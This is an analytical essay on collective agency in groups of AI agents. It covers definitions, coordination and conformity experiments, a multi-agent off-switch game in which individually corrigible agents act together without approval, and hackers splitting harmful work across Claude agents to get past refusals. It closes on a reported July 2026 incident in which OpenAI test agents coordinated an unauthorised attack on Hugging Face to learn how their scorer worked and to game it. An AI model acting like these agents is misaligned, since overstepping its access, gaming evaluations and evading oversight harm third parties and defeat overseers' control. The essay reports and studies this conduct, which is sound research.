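For the coarse model to be valid, an analyst must get the same probabilities by making a change in the detailed model and then simplifying the result as by simplifying the change and making it in the coarse model. The probabilities must also match when the analyst changes nothing. The group is a collective agent with a particular goal if the coarse model is valid and the group, in that model, responds rationally to the goal in every situation. Responding rationally usually means choosing whatever best serves the goal, given what everything else in the model does.

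The objection that goals are too easy to attribute applies here too. Anything counts as rational if its supposed goal is to be equally satisfied with every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two situations. This excludes the lectern but still allows contrived goals. An analyst could reduce that problem by naming the goal first and then testing it on changes not used to choose it.

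Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose such a system recommends one of two articles and receives a reward of 1 when the reader clicks on another article. Article A angers the reader 30% of the time, and article B 60%. Angry readers click with probability 0.8 and calm readers with probability 0.2, so an accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for article A. The next table also shows what happens if the two click rates are swapped.

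| | Prediction for article A | Prediction for article B | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Angry readers click more** | 0.38 | 0.56 | B |
| **Calm readers click more** | 0.62 | 0.44 | A |

A single agent trying to get clicks would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities, so the coarse model is valid and the whole system is an agent whose goal is the reward. But the critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's only goal is to get a high score from the critic. A standard check for incentives, applied to each part separately, suggests that neither has a reason to influence the reader's mood. The whole system does have a reason, and it angers readers when that leads to more clicks.

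Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that an actor-critic system could be viewed as one agent, but did not show why. The 2026 proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. A critic early in training would make mistakes, so the single-agent description would fit less well.

### A shared goal is not enough

Two agents can want exactly the same thing without forming a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a game like this one, in which two agents each choose between an old and a new file format. Each gets 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new format, but two separate agents can get stuck with the old one because either would get 0 by switching alone.

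If each agent instead chooses as though it moved first and the other would respond, both pick the new format, and the pair counts as a collective agent. Whether a group qualifies therefore depends partly on how its members reason. That could matter for copies of one model, which may reason about each other as Hofstadter described.

The two agents with deposits face a similar limit. Suppose the web service adds a bulk mode that works only when both agents flood it and gives each of them 7. After losing its deposit of 3, each would have 4, more than the 3 it gets now. But an agent that floods the service alone still gets only 2, so neither gains by switching alone. A single agent maximising the total would switch to the bulk mode, but the pair may not. Describing the pair as a single agent predicted its behaviour under the old conditions but may fail to do so under the new ones.

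### Ruling collective agency out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member follows a rule that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system, and if the coarse model merges none of the situations to which the group responds. The proof also assumes that every change in the coarse model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one.

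Suppose three scripts delete spam, shrink images and archive old files, all by fixed rules. Together they keep a server's disk from filling up. Because the scripts never adjust their rules, they have no collective goal in the sense of the definition, even though an observer might say that they want free space. If a new archive format took up more space than it saved, the archiving script would go on using it.

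The ban on merging situations keeps a group from seeming to adapt when it hasn't. If the coarse model labelled both a flood of spam and a flood of images "busy", the group might seem to change its behaviour on busy days even though only the mix of spam and images had changed.

The condition is less reassuring for language-model agents. It might be met if an analyst treats each model as a fixed rule whose inputs include every message it reads. But the agents could still change course together as soon as they read about an obstacle, which is the behaviour that would worry a safety team. Jørgensen and colleagues describe their result as a first example and call for a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges.

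### What the definition requires

Before anyone can apply the 2026 definition, they need to know a great deal about the system:

- its variables, and which ones influence which others;
- how its members would respond to changes, from experiments or from a reliable model;
- which members to treat as one unit, and how to translate between the detailed and coarse models;
- a proposed goal, and the kind of rationality to expect.

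When language-model agents can start further agents, even the group's membership may change during a task. The theory also describes behaviour that has settled into an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues note that it does not naturally cover agents that are still learning from each other, whose strategies may cycle.

An exact match between the two models is also rare, so the analyst has to decide how much error to accept. Jørgensen and colleagues tried an approximate version in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens vote on how much their country should pollute, and they benefit from their own country's pollution but suffer from the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new pollution levels. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to predict the levels as if each country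 were one agent, and tested it on 500 others. For comparison, they calculated the error from always predicting the original levels.

| How each country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, original levels |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% when they maximised their citizens' total benefit and by 89% under median voting, but increased it by 9% when a random citizen decided. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so how a group makes decisions can determine whether it behaves predictably as one agent.

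The result for random citizens is ambiguous. Once a citizen has been chosen, the country follows that person's preferences perfectly and so behaves like one agent. The model predicts poorly because the choice of citizen can't be known in advance. A high error can therefore mean that a group's goal is unpredictable rather than absent. The simulation is also highly idealized, with known preferences and simple formulas. Jørgensen and colleagues chose it as a proof of concept and left a full treatment of language-model agents to later work.

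### Whether the group adds anything

A sceptic could accept the mathematics and still say that talk of a group's goal only restates its members' incentives. Alexander and Morley (2021) describe a classical view of this kind, in which individual agency explains group agency.

The vending-machine case supports the sceptic's view about group agency. Describing the cartel as wanting high prices predicted what the sellers did until GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its partners by a cent. The sellers' individual payoffs explain both the agreement and its collapse, so the explanation doesn't need a group goal. The sellers resemble List's strikers, who act together for a while but remain separate agents.

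The article recommender is harder to explain away. Its parts fully determine its behaviour, but anyone who examined their goals one at a time would miss the incentive to anger readers. That incentive is easy to derive from the two goals by working out how the parts interact. But with hundreds of agents that keep changing each other's plans, the calculation may be impossible, and assuming a group goal may be the only way to predict their behaviour in time to intervene. This is a practical reason to speak of collective agency, but it doesn't show that the group has a mind.

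Some accounts of coordination start from individuals. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary research, which she uses to describe people as synchronising their intentions.

Another objection is that a group with an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and hands out the pieces, is arguably a single agent in several parts, with the helpers as its tools. The behavioural tests can't show whether the system is one agent or several, because it may pass them either way. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that some thinkers regard even one human mind as a collection of agent-like parts, in which case there may be no correct level at which to look for the agent.

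The difference still matters to whoever has to control the system. If the goal comes from the orchestrator, correcting or stopping the orchestrator should correct or stop the helpers too. One test is to give the orchestrator a different task. If the helpers switch to the new task, their goal came from the orchestrator. If they keep working towards the old goal, something else is sustaining it, such as their shared notes or their messages to each other.

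### Agency, correlation and obedience

Agents can also act alike without forming a collective agent. Copies of one model may separately reach the same conclusion, as Anthropic's sellers perhaps did when they matched prices. This is correlated behaviour. Or every agent may obey the same instruction, such as "deploy nothing on Fridays". In both cases a group goal may predict the agents' behaviour well on an ordinary day. The differences should appear when someone changes the conditions:

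- Block the usual way to reach the result. The members of a collective agent find another way and adjust their roles to fit. Correlated agents each respond alone, and may all try the same thing when they would do better to divide the work. Obedient agents keep following the instruction even if it no longer achieves anything.
- Disable one agent. In a collective agent, others take over its work. Correlated agents carry on with their own, and obedient agents fill the gap only if the instruction tells them to.
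- Cut every connection between the agents, including shared files. Correlation and obedience can continue, but a collective agent should soon lose its ability to adapt as a group.
- Withdraw the common instruction. Obedient agents stop. Correlated agents that never relied on it are unaffected, and a collective agent may keep pursuing its goal.
- Replace half the agents with a different model. Correlation should fall, while obedience and collective agency can survive if the new agents follow the instruction or join in the work.

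These are expectations based on the definitions, and real groups will often be mixed. An instruction such as "get this program working, whatever it takes" describes a result rather than an action. By obeying it, capable agents may share information, replace each other and work around obstacles, and so become a collective agent.

Most of these tests also require someone to interfere with the agents or run them again. After an accident, investigators may have only the logs, which record what the agents did but not what they would have done otherwise. Investigators can look for moments when conditions happened to change during the task, such as when an agent crashed or a password expired, and check whether the other agents adjusted their plans to compensate. They can also use statistical measures of coordination, which the next section covers.

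## What groups of language-model agents do that their members do not, 2024 to 2026

Statistical measures can show whether agents' actions fit together more closely than they would by chance. Since 2024, researchers have run many copies of a language model together to look for such patterns and to test whether groups are more capable or less safe than their individual members.

### Information that no single member has

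Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and a light comes on if their picks differ (a rule called exclusive-or). Someone who knows only one pick has a 50% chance of guessing whether the light is on, while someone who knows both can always tell. Together the picks give one bit of information about the light, but neither gives any alone. Information theorists call this synergy. If the two picks always matched and the light came on only when both were 1, either pick would be enough to tell whether the light was on, which is called redundancy.

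Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for synergy over time. One of his tests measures how well the state of the whole group predicts its own next state, and subtracts what each member's action predicts separately:

S = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*X<sub>k</sub>* now; *V* next).

Here *V* is the group's state, *X<sub>k</sub>* is member *k*'s action, and I is the information, in bits, that the first quantity gives about the second. If the light in the exclusive-or example stays the same in the next round, S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In the redundant example it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive score indicates synergy, but a group with both synergy and a lot of redundancy can score below zero. Riedl therefore also examines pairs of agents, and measures the information about their next moves that their current moves give together but neither gives alone.

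He applied these tests to a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 123 and every agent keeps halving its range, all ten soon try 12, for a total of 120, and 13, for a total of 130, and then they are stuck. To succeed, three of them have to choose 13 while seven choose 12, but nobody assigns those roles. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into complementary roles.

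Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

Short records can show synergy by accident, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data. On the first test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, although the pooled result was highly significant. On the pairwise test, 37% of groups were significant with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. But when Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted what agents would do if they only halved their ranges, only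 the third prompt still showed synergy. There is therefore better evidence that some synergy exists than that any particular prompt produces it.

The third prompt had a clearer effect on how predictable the groups were. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only with that prompt. Even then, adding a third agent's guesses did not improve on the prediction from the best pair. This suggests that the agents had adjusted to a common pattern, and it gives little evidence of information found only in the guesses of three or more agents together.

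Groups that coordinated more were not clearly more successful. With GPT-4.1, the success rate didn't differ significantly between the prompts. The next table shows the percentage of groups that found the target for each of four other models, with 100 groups per cell.

| Model | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
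| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas alone did as well as or better than the third prompt for three of the four models. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others might be doing. Riedl reduced this by telling the model to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once. Among the GPT-4.1 groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. That fits the idea that a team needs a shared aim as well as different contributions.

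Riedl doesn't claim that the groups outperformed a single agent. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses, so the game measures how well agents overcome a difficulty that exists only because there are ten of them. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in a game where all players have the same interest. The models were more volatile and more biased towards action.

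### Following the majority

Agents can also coordinate more simply, by copying what most of the others do. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

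Let *m* be the share of agents with opinion A minus the share with opinion B. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A was close to

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with each other. It fitted nearly all of the ten models they tested. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities.

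Suppose 60% of the agents favour A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0, an agent chooses A half the time, whatever the others favour. If *β* is 1, it chooses A about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. If *β* is 3, it chooses A about 77% of the time, so the majority grows. A stable majority can therefore form only if *β* is above 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger force, and the force required grows with the size of the group. Once everyone agrees, an agent that chooses again still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>2*β*</sup>), which is about 1.8% when *β* is 2. At that rate, a group of 50 would have about one dissenter at a time, and often none, while a group of 500 would have about nine. Dissenters become rare enough for complete agreement when *β* exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

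For most models *β* also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became extremely unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. When they let a group of 150 Llama agents split whenever it failed to agree, it broke into smaller groups that stayed together.

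All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the limits are weak evidence about current ones. More capable models generally had higher limits, and there is no obvious reason for that trend to have stopped. De Marzo and colleagues inferred the limits from how *β* changed with group size. They also measured how long GPT-4 Turbo groups took to agree, but ran only one group of 1,000.

De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because, as ScienceAlert's report on the study points out, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to do complex tasks together. A group that only agrees on an arbitrary label isn't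 pursuing a goal, so it isn't a collective agent by the tests in the previous section.

### Stuck with an opinion the group would not otherwise choose

Conformity becomes a safety problem when the majority is wrong. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with real opinions, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing views. The formula needed one more number, *h*, for the model's own preference:

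P(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

The next table shows what this formula gives for two made-up models that prefer A, one mildly (*h* = 0.1) and one strongly (*h* = 0.5). Both have a majority force of 2.

| Chance that an agent chooses A | Mild preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| When the others are evenly split | 60% | 88% |
| When 90% of the others favour B | 6% | 23% |

If 90% of a group starts with opinion B, agents with the mild preference choose B 94% of the time. The majority therefore grows slightly and then persists, although the same agents would have moved towards A from an even split. Agents with the strong preference choose A more than 10% of the time, which exceeds A's initial share, so the majority for B shrinks and the group eventually returns to A. At this majority force, the group can remain mostly at B if *h* is below about 0.27.

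Groups of real models got stuck on a view in some cases but not in others. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but when 90% started with "biological sex classification", almost every run stayed there. The same model always returned to "renewable energy" from "fossil fuels", and groups of Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on the gender question. More than 60% of the pairs of views fell in the range where a group can get stuck for Gemma, 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model. In further simulations with 20 random pairs per model, the formula correctly predicted which groups stay stuck.

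De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds and later removed them. On the gender question, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 turned the group to the other view, and it kept that view after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that "small numbers" of hostile agents can tip a group permanently, but 35 out of 85 is about 41% of everyone present. The more worrying finding is that the change can outlast the agents that caused it, because the remaining agents don't remember them but still see the majority they created.

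De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. A group that switches sides on the gender question is misaligned in this sense but not obviously less safe, because people disagree about which view is right. ScienceAlert gives an example with a more practical downside, in which coding agents keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the shared code.

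Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that groups can develop preferences even when no agent sees the whole group. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't, and each remembers only its last five meetings. In tests with four models and eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one.

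A Llama 3.1 70B agent with no history prefers the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more converge on "gay". Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". These differences can arise because an agent's first choice, which is all a developer would see when testing one agent at a time, doesn't reveal how it will respond to a history of matches and mismatches.

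The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Flint and colleagues report that GPT-4o agents started out neutral between the words "White" and "African", but the share of groups converging on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as group size increased. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

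This result seems to contradict the finding that large groups can't agree, but the two studies showed their agents different information. De Marzo's agents react to a list of everyone's opinions, and their tendency to follow the majority weakens as the list grows. Flint's agents deal with one partner at a time. Which result applies to a real group depends on what its members can see.

Groups of 24 GPT-4o agents showed only mild collective preferences, and a few large groups of Llama agents never reached agreement. To save computing time, Flint and colleagues mostly recorded each model's probabilities once and simulated the groups from those records, after checking that this matched live runs. They use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, and they state that this does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values.

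In both sets of experiments, every agent in a group ran on the same model, the choice had two options, and a wrong choice had no consequences. A group that mixed models might be harder to trap, because members with a strong preference could start moving the group back to the option they prefer. It could also be easier to trap if some members conform much more than others.

### Identical choices

Agents can do the same thing without seeing each other's choices. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance" because copies of a model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, even with countless options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a shared project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic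 asked a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures.

This matters most when people rely on several agents to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers is right 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right 80% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. Shared mistakes also make it much more likely that every agent fails at once. If each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain error, independent agents will practically never all make it, while agents that always make the same mistakes will all make it 10% of the time.

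Anthropic observed similar behavior when agents shared a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The result resembles mutual defection in the web-service example. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

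Agents in the real world will have different instructions and histories, and not all will run on Claude, so Anthropic expects them to vary more than this. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

### Whether a group is more capable

The best evidence so far that coordination helps comes from a search for security flaws. Anthropic gave each of 45 agents its own computer, access to a shared forum and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Anthropic compared this group with its usual method, in which agents work alone on sections of code that it assigns.

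With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 10 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3 for the independent agents, but the independent agents had to keep to the core code, and about half of the group's flaws were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Its rounded figures still put the group somewhat ahead, with about 5 flaws per million tokens compared with 3, but a difference of that size could be due to chance when the independent agents found only 21 flaws.

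The group's freedom to choose where to look may therefore explain much of its advantage. A single agent with the same freedom and budget would be a better comparison. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The group's members did build tools for themselves and specialise in kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this kind of coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but the experiment does not show that it already does. The model also mattered, since a group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

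Searching for flaws is easy to divide, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a harder task, which was to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but the groups adopted few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes adopted.

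None of the groups made a good game. Appointing one agent as chief executive or assigning roles in advance made little difference, so a lack of hierarchy doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which adding more agents of the same kind would not improve.

A group might be more useful when its members know different things. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent therefore prefers the first candidate, but together they know four points for the second and three for the first. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups of people often get it wrong because they mainly discuss what everyone already knows.

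Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, with 400 trials per model. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Four agents voting at random would produce a majority for the better option 31% of the time, since ties don't count, so most groups gained little or nothing from discussion. The agents either failed to mention the decisive facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree, even though, unlike the bargainers in Fearon's model, they had no reason to hide anything.

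Telling agents to trust each other more would not be a safe remedy, because an agent that trusted all its colleagues would share facts more successfully but would also be easier to deceive. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

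Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general ability may first arise in a network of agents with complementary skills instead of in a single system. The idea is plausible, since companies already divide work among specialists. But the flaw-finding agents were copies of one model with the same tools, and such a group mostly does more of what each member could do with more time. The hidden-profile test is closer to the network Tomašev and colleagues describe, because its members hold different pieces of the answer, and most models did badly on it. The jump to 85% with Mythos 5 suggests that this obstacle may not last long, though giving one agent all the facts still worked better wherever that was possible.

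### Agents that would each wait for approval

Safety tests usually examine one agent at a time, but a property that holds for each agent can fail for the group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that this can happen with corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or stop a system.

The starting point is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will block the action whenever it would do harm. The agent therefore waits out of self-interest, since it is unsure what is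 good and the person knows better.

This depends on the person's judgement. If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still more than acting. At 45%, waiting is worth 1.5, which is less than acting, so the agent acts without asking.

In the first two-agent example, two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for its government or switch off. The first number in each cell is the payoff to country A's system.

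| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is switched off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. Each system is corrigible by that test. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. The game has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both act without approval.

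Agrawal and colleagues count a group as incorrigible if it has at least one equilibrium in which some agent prefers not to wait. This standard is strict, because here both systems waiting is also an equilibrium, and it is better for both. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 4*q* to A and acting is worth 3 + *q*, so A waits if *q* is above one third. The result therefore shows that two corrigible systems can fail together, but it does not show that they usually will. The danger also comes from a lack of trust. If each system could prove that it was bound to wait, neither would have a reason to act first, so the commitment devices described earlier could support human oversight as well as trade.

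The second construction is more surprising because the agents don't compete. Both get the same payoff, which depends on which actions go ahead. An agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *k* measures how often the person makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a single agent waits if *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*k* and *σ*²/2*k*. For example, if *σ* and *k* are both 1, it waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range, it is so confident in its action that it expects to lose more from a mistaken refusal than to gain from the person's advice.

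Suppose agents A and B can each take an action with an average value of 0.4. This is below the 0.5 threshold for acting without approval, so each would wait if it were alone. If both act, however, each action is worth an extra 0.15. When B is going to act, A's action is worth 0.55 on average, so A acts without waiting, and the same is true for B when A is going to act. Both acting without approval is therefore an equilibrium, even though each agent passes the test alone and both want the same outcome.

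If the value of doing both is exactly the sum of the separate values, individually corrigible agents remain corrigible in groups of any size. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because even a small bonus or penalty for acting together can break that guarantee. In the example, the bonus changes the outcome because the average of 0.4 is already close to the limit of 0.5. An agent with an average of 0.2 would still wait. A more reliable overseer also widens the range of averages at which an agent waits, and if the overseer never errs, waiting is never worse than acting.

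Developers could therefore reduce this risk by improving the overseer's decisions or by separating tasks so that their combined value is roughly the sum of their individual values. These results concern idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models. A language model may wait because it was trained to ask for permission, and the argument wouldn't apply to such a model unless it began to weigh what it would lose by asking.

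### Safeguards that check one agent at a time

Groups of agents have already gotten past a safeguard that works on single agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the operation into tasks that looked harmless, then gave the tasks to other Claude agents. Each agent could carry out its part without seeing what the whole operation was for. The harmful goal came from the hackers rather than the group of agents, but the case shows that a model's refusal to do something harmful may not carry over to a group of its copies.

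Agents have also formed connections that nobody set up for them. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Evaluators who treat each run as a separate test of one agent could misread such results, because a later agent may depend on what an earlier one left behind.

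## The OpenAI agents' joint attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI meant the agents in its separate tests to work alone. In July 2026, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation.

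The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the main message board and about 1,300 agents' transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that this may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

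### Why the agents looked for each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, so some tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

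On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the hidden data without using the flaw, but hesitated to rely on this method. A published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

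Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. They had trouble correcting the mistake because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others its score.

The agents turned to Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that most had several reasons for joining, which the next table lists.

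| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program in the agent's task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

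About 60 of the 100 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Still, many were already confident that their task was impossible, so it makes sense that they cared more about the scorer than about stealing answers.

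### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task but a much larger reasoning budget. The agent that had started the board gave it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, in which participants specialised in separate "lanes".

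The agents also developed rules for sharing files and tools. Some items had an "owner", and other agents could post HOLD or VETO to stop a change. In one team, an important file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate with a backup checked how the team had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well elsewhere. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before a riskier step, and another complained that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD.

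On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign some messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages in all. At least one agent accepted a signature without checking it. A valid signature identifies who made a promise but doesn't show whether they will keep it.

Promises mattered because running some experiments could ruin an agent's own task. Coordinators told other agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to honour its commitment because the result "saves hundreds". There was no deposit to forfeit or contract to enforce, so only persuasion could hold the first agent to its promise. It decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that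 it ran the experiment.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they expected the scorer to reject them anyway. That alone doesn't explain why they volunteered, since an agent that cared only about its own task would refuse even a small loss. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and its experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. On average, the others would gain two passes and the volunteer would lose 0.05. METR noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work, but the agent that proposed one type of risky experiment abandoned its own version because it judged the danger to its task too great.

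### Who objected

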